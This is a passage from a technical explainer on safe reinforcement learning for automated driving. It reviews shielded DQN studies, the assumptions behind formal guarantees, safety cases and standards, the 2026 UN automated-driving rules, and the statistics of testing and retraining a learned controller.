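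The shield can also supply examples of dangerous actions without any crashes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019), a double DQN drove on a three-lane motorway with a handwritten rule that enforced a minimum gap. Whenever the rule blocked an action, the program replaced it with a safe one and stored the blocked action with a large penalty in a separate buffer, which supplied half of every training batch. This makes up for the rarity of collisions in ordinary experience, but the network learns to avoid everything the rule forbids, including actions that would not have led to a crash.

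Baheri and colleagues added a second network that predicted the next few states. If any of those states broke the gap rule, the agent received another penalty. In 3,000 test runs, the agent with both modules had significantly fewer collisions than the agent with the handwritten rule alone. It still had some collisions, and had more in denser traffic.

Alshiekh and colleagues recommend keeping the shield on after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions even if it was penalised for them. If it instead received the ordinary reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one.

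Sharifi and colleagues tested whether a DQN trained with a safety module would still avoid collisions once the module was removed. The module used logical rules, such as that a move to the left is safe only if there is a left lane with no vehicle nearby. Keeping the lane was always allowed, because a separate controller managed the speed. They trained one DQN with the module and one without, then tested both without it in 50 episodes of recorded motorway traffic. The agent trained with the module collided in 2 episodes and the other in 14. The first agent had therefore learned to avoid some collisions without the module, although with so few episodes its true collision rate could be as high as 14%.

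It is doubtful that most of the remaining collisions were unavoidable. Sharifi and colleagues think they were, because the recorded cars could not react to the agent. But with the module switched on, the agent received no collision penalties in 1,500 training episodes. If 4% of episodes contained an unavoidable collision, there should have been about 60. Unless the test traffic was much harder than the training traffic, the module would probably have prevented some of these collisions.

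### Collisions that become abandoned manoeuvres

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* added a shield to agents that were trained without one and whose reward had no penalty for short times to collision. The shield checked their decisions before they were carried out. A lane change required a time to collision of at least 2 seconds with the vehicles ahead and behind in the platoon's lane, and a speed change required at least 1 second in the car's own lane. If a check failed, the car gave up the attempt to join.

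The table gives the range of results over four traffic levels, all with the platoon lane at its busiest. A failure means joining in the wrong place or not joining before the road ended.

| Agent with shield | Joined | Failed | Collided | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.0% | 6.1–8.3% |
| Double DQN | 95.5–97.1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0% | 2.8–4.3% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.0–0.1% | 2.8–5.2% |

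The shield turned nearly all the collisions into abandoned attempts. It also stopped some attempts that would have succeeded with less than 2 seconds to spare. For the two value-based agents, the shield still worked much better than adding a penalty to the reward, which had left their success rates below 90% in the same traffic. With the shield, double DQN did about as well as PPO, so PPO's advantage in the original comparison depended partly on how each agent learned to avoid risk.

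Abandoning an attempt does little harm here, since the car can stay in its lane, but it would be a bigger problem on a slip road that is about to end. Stricter checks also prevent more manoeuvres. An earlier lane-changing agent by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, cited in the platoon study, avoided collisions by predicting every position other cars could reach, but it achieved its goal in only 75% to 88% of attempts.

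Adding a shield after training does not always ruin a policy. The shield blocked only a few per cent of the actions the platoon agents attempted. The motorway agent in the study by Kalweit and colleagues, however, had learned without any of the three rules and could hardly use what it had learned once they were imposed.

### When other cars do something unexpected

Many safety layers assume that other drivers will keep driving as they are. In *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a controller rejects a DQN's lane change if the predicted paths conflict, and it assumes that other cars keep their current speed and lane. This check cannot account for a car moving into the same gap from the other side.

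*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such surprises matter. The agent chose whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane on a simulated two-lane road. Four checks compared its distances to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane with a safe distance similar to the one in RSS. In a harder version of the test, a nearby car in the next lane sometimes forced its way into the agent's lane.

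The simplest shielded agent was a DQN that tried its actions in order of value until one passed the safety check. A second version improved the rules by treating a car on the lane line as being in both lanes and by letting the agent turn back partway through a lane change. The full method used these improved rules with up to 11 DQNs, each trained on a different subset of the actions. If the rules rejected the first network's choice, a network trained without that action chose instead. Yan and colleagues also replaced the ordinary reward with one that gave credit for speed only at a safe distance.

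| Agent | Collision-free episodes, ordinary traffic | Collision-free episodes, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| DQN with checks | 100% | 38.0% |
| DQN with checks and improved rules | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full method | 100% | 92.9% |

The first shielded agent's perfect record in ordinary traffic was almost no guide to how it would cope with cars that forced their way in. Most of the recovery came from better rules, and the additional networks and new reward contributed about five percentage points. The full method still crashed in about one in 14 episodes. The other cars started at only 5 to 6 metres per second (around 20 kilometres an hour), so these tests give little idea of how the method would perform at motorway speeds.

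### What a formal guarantee assumes

Some shields come with a mathematical proof. Alshiekh and colleagues construct theirs as follows:

1. The designer writes the safety requirement in formal logic and supplies a simplified model of everything the surroundings might do after each action.
2. An algorithm treats driving as a game in which the surroundings choose what happens next and the car chooses how to respond.
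3. It finds every state from which the car can avoid breaking the requirement for ever, whatever the surroundings do within the model.
4. The shield permits only the actions that are certain to keep the car in those states.

The proof does not depend on the network's values, so it holds for any learning algorithm, however badly the network is trained. The shield also blocks only what it must under the model.

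The model does not need probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen. If another car does something outside the model, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the guarantee no longer applies. The shield also needs correct information. If a sensor overestimates the gap to the car in front by 3 metres, the shield will accept an actual gap of 41.1 metres for a truck that needs 44.1. A car hidden behind an obstacle does not appear in the measurements, so the designer has to allow for one in the model.

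RSS has a similar basis. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes its aim as rules that, under stated assumptions, provably prevent collisions if followed. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that RSS assumes everyone else follows the rules too. The numbers in the formula are also assumptions. If a wet road reduces the truck's braking from 3 to 2 metres per second squared and the car in front can still brake at 8, the safe distance rises from 44 metres to 65. If the car in front hits something and stops instantly, the truck would need 58.2 metres even when braking at 3. At a following distance of 44.1 metres, it would hit the car at about 9 metres per second in the worst case the formula allows for.

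Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no action can protect a car from being hit when others surround it, and that a driver who prepared for every conceivable behaviour could not drive at all. RSS therefore formalises a duty of care, under which responsibility for a collision falls on whoever failed to make the proper response. A car that follows the rules should not cause a collision, but it can still be in one. Collision rates count collisions whether or not the car caused them, so a proof about RSS does not translate into a collision rate.

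### When no safe action remains

A shield that checks only one step ahead can let a vehicle reach a state where it can no longer avoid a collision. At 15 metres per second, with one decision a second, the truck must start braking when it is 45 metres from a stationary car, but a check for collisions within the next second would still permit "cruise" at that distance.

The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues construct avoid this by checking where each action could lead. In their example, a water tank must not hold more than 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. As long as the system starts in a safe state and the model is correct, the shield always permits at least one action.

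Handwritten rules usually rely on a default action instead. Sharifi and colleagues always allow the car to keep its lane, and the safety rule of Kalweit and colleagues does too. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty, but the speed controller has to deal with any danger ahead. Yan and colleagues have the car hold its speed when all four checks fail, and their table of safe actions marks this as safe. Holding speed may be a reasonable compromise when one car is too close in front and another is too close behind, but nothing in the rules shows that it avoids a crash.

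Baheri and colleagues choose between maintaining speed, braking and braking hard according to the time to collision. A designer could also compare predicted impact speeds, since braking reduces harm even when it comes too late to prevent the crash. Whatever the default action is, counting how often the car needs it is useful, because frequent use means the shield intervenes too late or its assumptions do not match the traffic.

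### Whether the learning still matters

In the tests by Yan and colleagues, most of the improvement in safety came from the rules. This largely supports the objection that the learned policy contributes little to safety if the rules prevent the collisions.

The usual reply is that learning makes the car more efficient within the rules. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) provide a fairly direct test of this claim in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*. Connected cars on a simulated three-lane road tried to form platoons by changing lanes. Each car had its own value network, and the cars shared a reward. A car could change lanes only if its time to collision with vehicles in the new lane was more than 2.5 seconds. A second check stopped two connected cars from moving into the same gap at once, and conventional controllers handled steering and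 following distance.

The learned policies had no collisions in 100 episodes at any share of connected cars. A hundred episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%, and the study did not test which checks were necessary by switching them off one at a time. A handwritten rule called Greedy was subject to the same two lane-change checks, which makes it a useful comparison for efficiency. Greedy moved towards the nearest connected car if the move was also safe and worthwhile for the car itself.

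| Connected cars in traffic | In a platoon, Greedy | In a platoon, learned | Vehicles per hour and lane, Greedy | Vehicles per hour and lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 28% | 35% | 1,454 | 1,457 |
| 37.5% | 69% | 81% | 1,726 | 1,739 |
| 50% | 79% | 89% | 1,884 | 1,909 |

The learned policy formed clearly more platoons. Its extra filter against pointless lane changes did not explain this, since 88% of connected cars were still in a platoon at the highest share without the filter. But the benefit to traffic was small. Road capacity rose by about 1% at most, average speed hardly changed, and the learned policy needed more lane changes.

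In the study by Yan and colleagues, learning made a bigger difference when cars had to leave the motorway. The DQN with checks and improved rules took the exit in 50.2% of episodes, compared with 80.2% for the full method. Both avoided collisions in more than 99% of episodes. The two agents differed in their reward and networks, so better learning probably explains most of the gain.

A developer can measure how much the rules and the training each contribute to safety by putting an agent that chooses actions at random behind the same safety layer. If the random agent collides no more often than the trained one, the rules account for the safety, and the training is useful only if it gets the car to its destination sooner or more often. If the random agent collides more often, the rules fail to prevent some collisions that the trained agent avoids, and a retrained network might not avoid them.

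## Building a safety case for a learned driving controller

Before a truck like this can drive itself on a public road, its developer has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator, that the whole vehicle is safe enough. The developer usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A collision rate from a simulator is only one piece of that evidence.

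### A short safety case for the truck

Suppose a DQN decides when a truck enters an intersection, and a safety layer can block "go". The main claim of the safety case might be that, in the stated conditions, the truck's decisions to enter lead to a collision in at most one in a million crossings.

That figure is invented, but it isn't especially strict. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States, or 1.9 per million miles. If the truck made one such crossing per mile, its crossings alone could cause about half as many crashes per mile as human drivers have in all their driving.

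The claim covers only these operating conditions:

- twelve named intersections without traffic lights
- daylight and a dry road
- crossing traffic at up to 20 metres per second
- brakes that slow the fully loaded truck by at least 3 metres per second squared
- cameras and laser sensors in working order

If a condition no longer holds, a fallback policy stops the truck before the line, or drives it out of the junction if it has already entered. The developer then needs an argument for each hazard.

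| Hazard | Argument | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle hides a crossing car | A fixed rule keeps the truck slow enough to stop before the crossing point until it has a clear view | Sight lines measured at each junction; braking tests with a full load |
| The network chooses "go" when the gap is too short | The safety layer blocks any entry that the truck cannot finish before the other car arrives | Tests that force "go" in thousands of dangerous situations |
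| A crossing car drives faster than expected | The layer assumes 25 metres per second, 5 more than the operating conditions allow | Speeds recorded at the twelve junctions |
| The truck stops halfway across | After entry, the layer allows braking only where it avoids a collision | Simulated surprises at every point of the crossing |
| The sensors miss or misplace a car | Both kinds of sensor must report a clear road, and the safety margins cover their errors | Sensor errors measured on the road; a search for failures with errors of that size |
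| The truck waits so long that drivers behind it overtake | After 60 seconds it calls a remote operator | Waiting times and overtaking recorded on site |

Splitting the argument can make it easier to test. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous entry in one crossing out of 1,000, and the layer fails to block one dangerous entry out of 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous entry gets through once in a million crossings. Supporting each rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The network's trials are ordinary crossings, and the layer's are dangerous situations with a forced "go". Both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. Testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would take about three million crossings.

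However, some failures affect the network and the layer together. If the sensors miss a crossing car, both treat the road as empty. If such misses cause a collision in one crossing out of 100,000, the collision rate is ten times the target, however well the network and the layer work. Evidence about the sensors is therefore at least as important as evidence about the DQN.

### Where a value network resists the usual methods

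Safety engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and then to a test. In a handwritten controller, "do not enter if a crossing car is less than three seconds away" is a line of code. With a DQN, the requirement exists only as a collision penalty that the agent can trade against arriving early, and engineers can't tell from the reward's break-even risk what the trained network will do. The developer therefore has to write the requirement down separately and test the network against it.

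Q-values don't help much either, because they are not probabilities of harm. With the truck's original rewards and discount factor, a Q-value of 3.0 could mean a 23.5-second crossing with no risk of collision or a 12-second crossing with a 22% risk. If a safety case requires a collision probability, developers have to estimate it through repeated simulation or with a separate model trained to predict collisions, and then check that the estimate is accurate.

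Retraining a DQN to correct the truck's behaviour at one junction can change its behaviour at another, because all the network's decisions depend on the same weights. With a handwritten controller, an engineer can usually work out which decisions a rule change affects.

### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a memory error that corrupts the network's weights. It does not cover a DQN that runs correctly but still pulls out in front of a car.

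ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is inadequate for the situation. Most of the collisions in DQN research are of this kind. The standard directs developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and to reduce the risk from both known scenarios and those they have not yet found. A search for failures is useful evidence under this standard, but it can't show that every failure has been found.

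UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the subjects that a safety case must address. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark, but it requires developers to keep checking the safety case against data from use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of the two ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles, from their safety requirements and data to monitoring after release.

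None of these documents gives a recipe for a DQN. The most practical guide may be AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. It has six stages, which could apply to the truck as follows:

1. **Scope.** State that the network chooses when to enter and that the safety layer can overrule it.
2. **Requirements.** Turn each hazard into something measurable, such as a dangerous proposal in no more than one crossing out of 1,000.
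3. **Data.** Justify the simulated traffic and count how many dangerous situations the replay buffer contained. The agent's own choices partly determine what data it collects, so describing the simulator alone is not enough.
4. **Learning.** Record the reward, discount factor and random seeds, and the reason for keeping this version of the network.
5. **Verification.** Test the network in situations that nobody used for training or for choosing the version.
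6. **Deployment.** Check the network on the truck's own computer and sensors, and monitor whether the operating conditions hold.

### The UN rules in late 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can put into its own law.

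The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object from 30 July, the date of the notice (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a manufacturer to have a safety management system and to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But the draft global template contained no numerical performance requirement, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, so the truck's developer would have to choose and defend a figure such as one in a million.

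The rules are also technology-neutral, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer may use a DQN, but must support it with the same kind of argument that a handwritten controller would need.

More specific requirements for learned systems may follow. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, describes a Japanese proposal from October 2026 to examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The proposal raises concerns that such systems give little insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. A frozen DQN's behaviour is easier to reproduce, because an investigator with a complete log can replay its decision, but it remains difficult to find out why the network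 assigned a higher value to "go" than to "stop". GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

National rules differ in how much they require. The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA, the road safety agency, is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, with comments open until July 2027. China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the global template and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a person within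 their operating conditions.

### How many miles would prove it

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by driving the vehicle until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles required is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives R = 0.9999999891. With C = 0.95,

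n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles

Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles. With 10,000 vehicles, it would take six weeks.

The requirement of 275 million miles is optimistic because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. A vehicle as safe as the benchmark would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 22% for a vehicle twice as safe and to about 75% for one ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate near the benchmark to within 20%, rather than just set an upper limit.

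Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the claim that the injury rate is no worse than the benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. That is a realistic amount of testing, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low death rate, particularly for a truck that drives slowly most of the time and occasionally pulls out in front of fast traffic.

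### Why retraining reopens the question

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. If the developer retrains the network halfway, the earlier miles were driven by a different controller. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 vehicles driving nonstop cover only about 180 million miles in a month, so a company that retrained monthly would replace each network before it had driven the required distance.

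Retraining can make a driving agent worse. In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) trained wait-or-go DQNs on one simulated junction and then on another. The networks' success at the first junction fell, but stayed above that of networks never trained there. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that more training data does not always improve a reinforcement learning driver, and proposes a method meant to prevent this. Retraining from scratch also brings back the variation between random seeds.

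The old evidence need not be worthless. If two networks choose the same action at every step of a crossing, in the same traffic, the outcome is the same. The new network's collision rate therefore satisfies

p_new ≤ p_old + d × c

Here d is the share of crossings in which the networks disagree at least once, and c is the new network's collision rate in those crossings. Suppose d is 2% and the developer will accept at most one additional collision per million crossings. Then c can be as high as one in 20,000. Supporting that limit takes about 60,000 collision-free crossings in which the networks disagree, instead of three million crossings overall.

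This works only if the networks rarely disagree. Each crossing involves at least 16 decisions. If the networks disagree on 5% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, 56% of crossings contain at least one disagreement and the test needs about 1.7 million crossings. Policy churn could easily cause that much disagreement, even if most of it is harmless. A safety layer that stays the same through retraining is a better basis for the argument, because the tests with a forced "go" remain valid whatever the network has learned.

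Developers also use regression tests, which run every new version through a fixed set of situations, including all known failures. These tests are good at detecting old problems that return, but much worse at finding new ones. If retraining creates a failure that affects one crossing in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 randomly chosen crossings has a 90% chance of missing it.

Regulators have not settled how much change should require a new approval. In May 2026, the UN drafting group listed system updates and their thresholds for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including how it controls changes, so that model updates would not need re-approval. Such an audit could confirm that a developer ran the right tests on a retrained DQN, but it couldn't replace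 the test results. The approved process should therefore at least set limits on disagreement and on collisions that a new version has to meet before release.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation can replace much of the repeated physical testing. A tester can send a hidden car towards the truck 100,000 times without endangering anyone, and can give two versions of a network identical traffic. Under the UN rules, manufacturers can use such evidence if they show that the virtual tests are credible. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

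The simulator's credibility depends partly on its physics, which is fairly easy to check. Suppose the simulated truck can brake at 3 metres per second squared, but the real one can only brake at 2.7. From 15 metres per second, the real truck needs 41.7 metres to stop instead of 37.5. If the safety layer relies on the simulated figure, the truck could hit a stationary car at 4.7 metres per second after a decision that was safe in simulation. A few days of braking tests on a track would reveal the discrepancy.

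Human behaviour is harder to check. *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (Tram, Jansson and colleagues, 2018) simulated other drivers with predefined behaviours and intentions. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent collided in 1.75% of tests, and one with a recurrent network, which can use earlier observations to infer what a driver intends, collided in 0.85%. The improvement would carry over to a real junction only if real drivers revealed their intentions in a similar way to the simulated ones.

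Recordings from real roads avoid this problem, but the recorded drivers cannot brake or swerve in response to the controller's choices. Isele and Cosgun recorded traffic at a T-junction in California with an automated car's laser sensors, while a person in the car marked when a left turn would be safe. They trained a DQN on about a minute of this recording, in which roughly 20 cars passed. The network could wait, which advanced the recording, or go, which counted as a success or a collision according to the person's labels.

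On a separate recording from the same junction, success levelled off at about 80%. Training in simulation first roughly halved the number of updates needed to reach 90% on the training recording. A network adjusted to the real recording consistently timed out when tested in the simulator again. Isele and Cosgun suspect that it had overfitted to the small amount of data. Their results are preliminary, but they show that success has to be measured separately in a simulator and with real sensor data.

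### Releasing the truck in stages

A staged release limits how many people a mistake can harm while the developer collects evidence that simulation cannot provide. For the truck, the stages might be:

1. Run the new network in the background while the old one, or a person, drives.
2. Let the new network drive on a closed track.
3. Let it drive at one quiet public junction with a safety driver.
4. Add junctions and vehicles, and remove the safety driver only when the evidence supports it.

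The background stage measures how often the networks disagree in real traffic. It can't show what would have happened if the truck had acted differently, because other drivers respond to what the truck actually does. A safety driver creates a similar gap, because whenever the driver brakes, somebody has to estimate whether the truck would have crashed.

Early stages are good at catching large errors. Suppose a hundred trucks each make 50 crossings a day. If a new network collides once in 10,000 crossings, the trucks have a 95% chance of at least one collision within about six days. Supporting a claim that it collides only once in a million crossings takes about 600 days without a collision, and the traffic at the junctions, among other things, can change in that time.

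Developers can learn faster from warning signs that are more common than collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested several on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could reveal that a new network drives closer to other vehicles than the old one did, but they cannot establish its collision rate, because nobody knows in advance how many near misses by a DQN correspond to one crash.

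The UN rules require manufacturers to continue monitoring after release and to report serious safety events. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also lists data recording among the requirements. For a DQN, the record should include the network's version, its inputs, all its Q-values and any action that the safety layer blocked. Without a record of blocked actions, a network could get steadily worse for months without the manufacturer noticing, because the safety layer would keep blocking its unsafe choices.

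### Value-based agents on real vehicles

The closest thing to a road test of a value-based agent seems to be an experiment by Nassef, Sequeira and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Lane Merge Coordination for Connected Vehicles*. They trained a DQN and a dueling DQN on recordings from two American motorways, then used the dueling version on a test track. The dueling DQN ran on a central computer and chose between accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. The computer sent these choices to cars as recommendations over a mobile network, and each car could accept, reject or abort a recommendation.

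Four cars took part, three of them connected to the system. Under the system's recommendations, the cars were mostly 48 to 60 metres apart, compared with 5 to 70 metres when people merged without help. In 99.9% of measurements, the recommendation arrived less than 288 milliseconds after a car or camera reported a position. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.3 metres in that time.

The experiment shows that a value network can produce usable recommendations for real cars in real time. Nassef and colleagues do not report a collision rate, and a few merges on a closed track would not have been enough to estimate a useful one.

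No company appears to have publicly documented using a DQN or another value-based agent to make driving decisions in a commercial vehicle. This is only weak evidence that no company uses one, because companies publish little about the software they deploy.

The best-known driving research from companies uses methods that learn a policy. In 2018 Kendall and colleagues at Wayve trained a real car to follow a lane with DDPG, an actor-critic method, while a safety driver stopped it whenever it went wrong. In 2022 Lu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation of human drivers with another actor-critic method, which reduced failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. In 2025 Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used a version of PPO to train a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, where the policy also controlled the other vehicles.

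These studies give little direct support to a safety case for a DQN because their algorithms and driving tasks are different. A developer who chose a DQN for the truck could not cite any public record of a similar system in service. One practical advantage of a DQN is its short list of actions. An assessor can test "stop", "cruise" and "go" in every situation on a list and check how the safety layer responds to each action, which is impossible for a system that can choose any path and speed.
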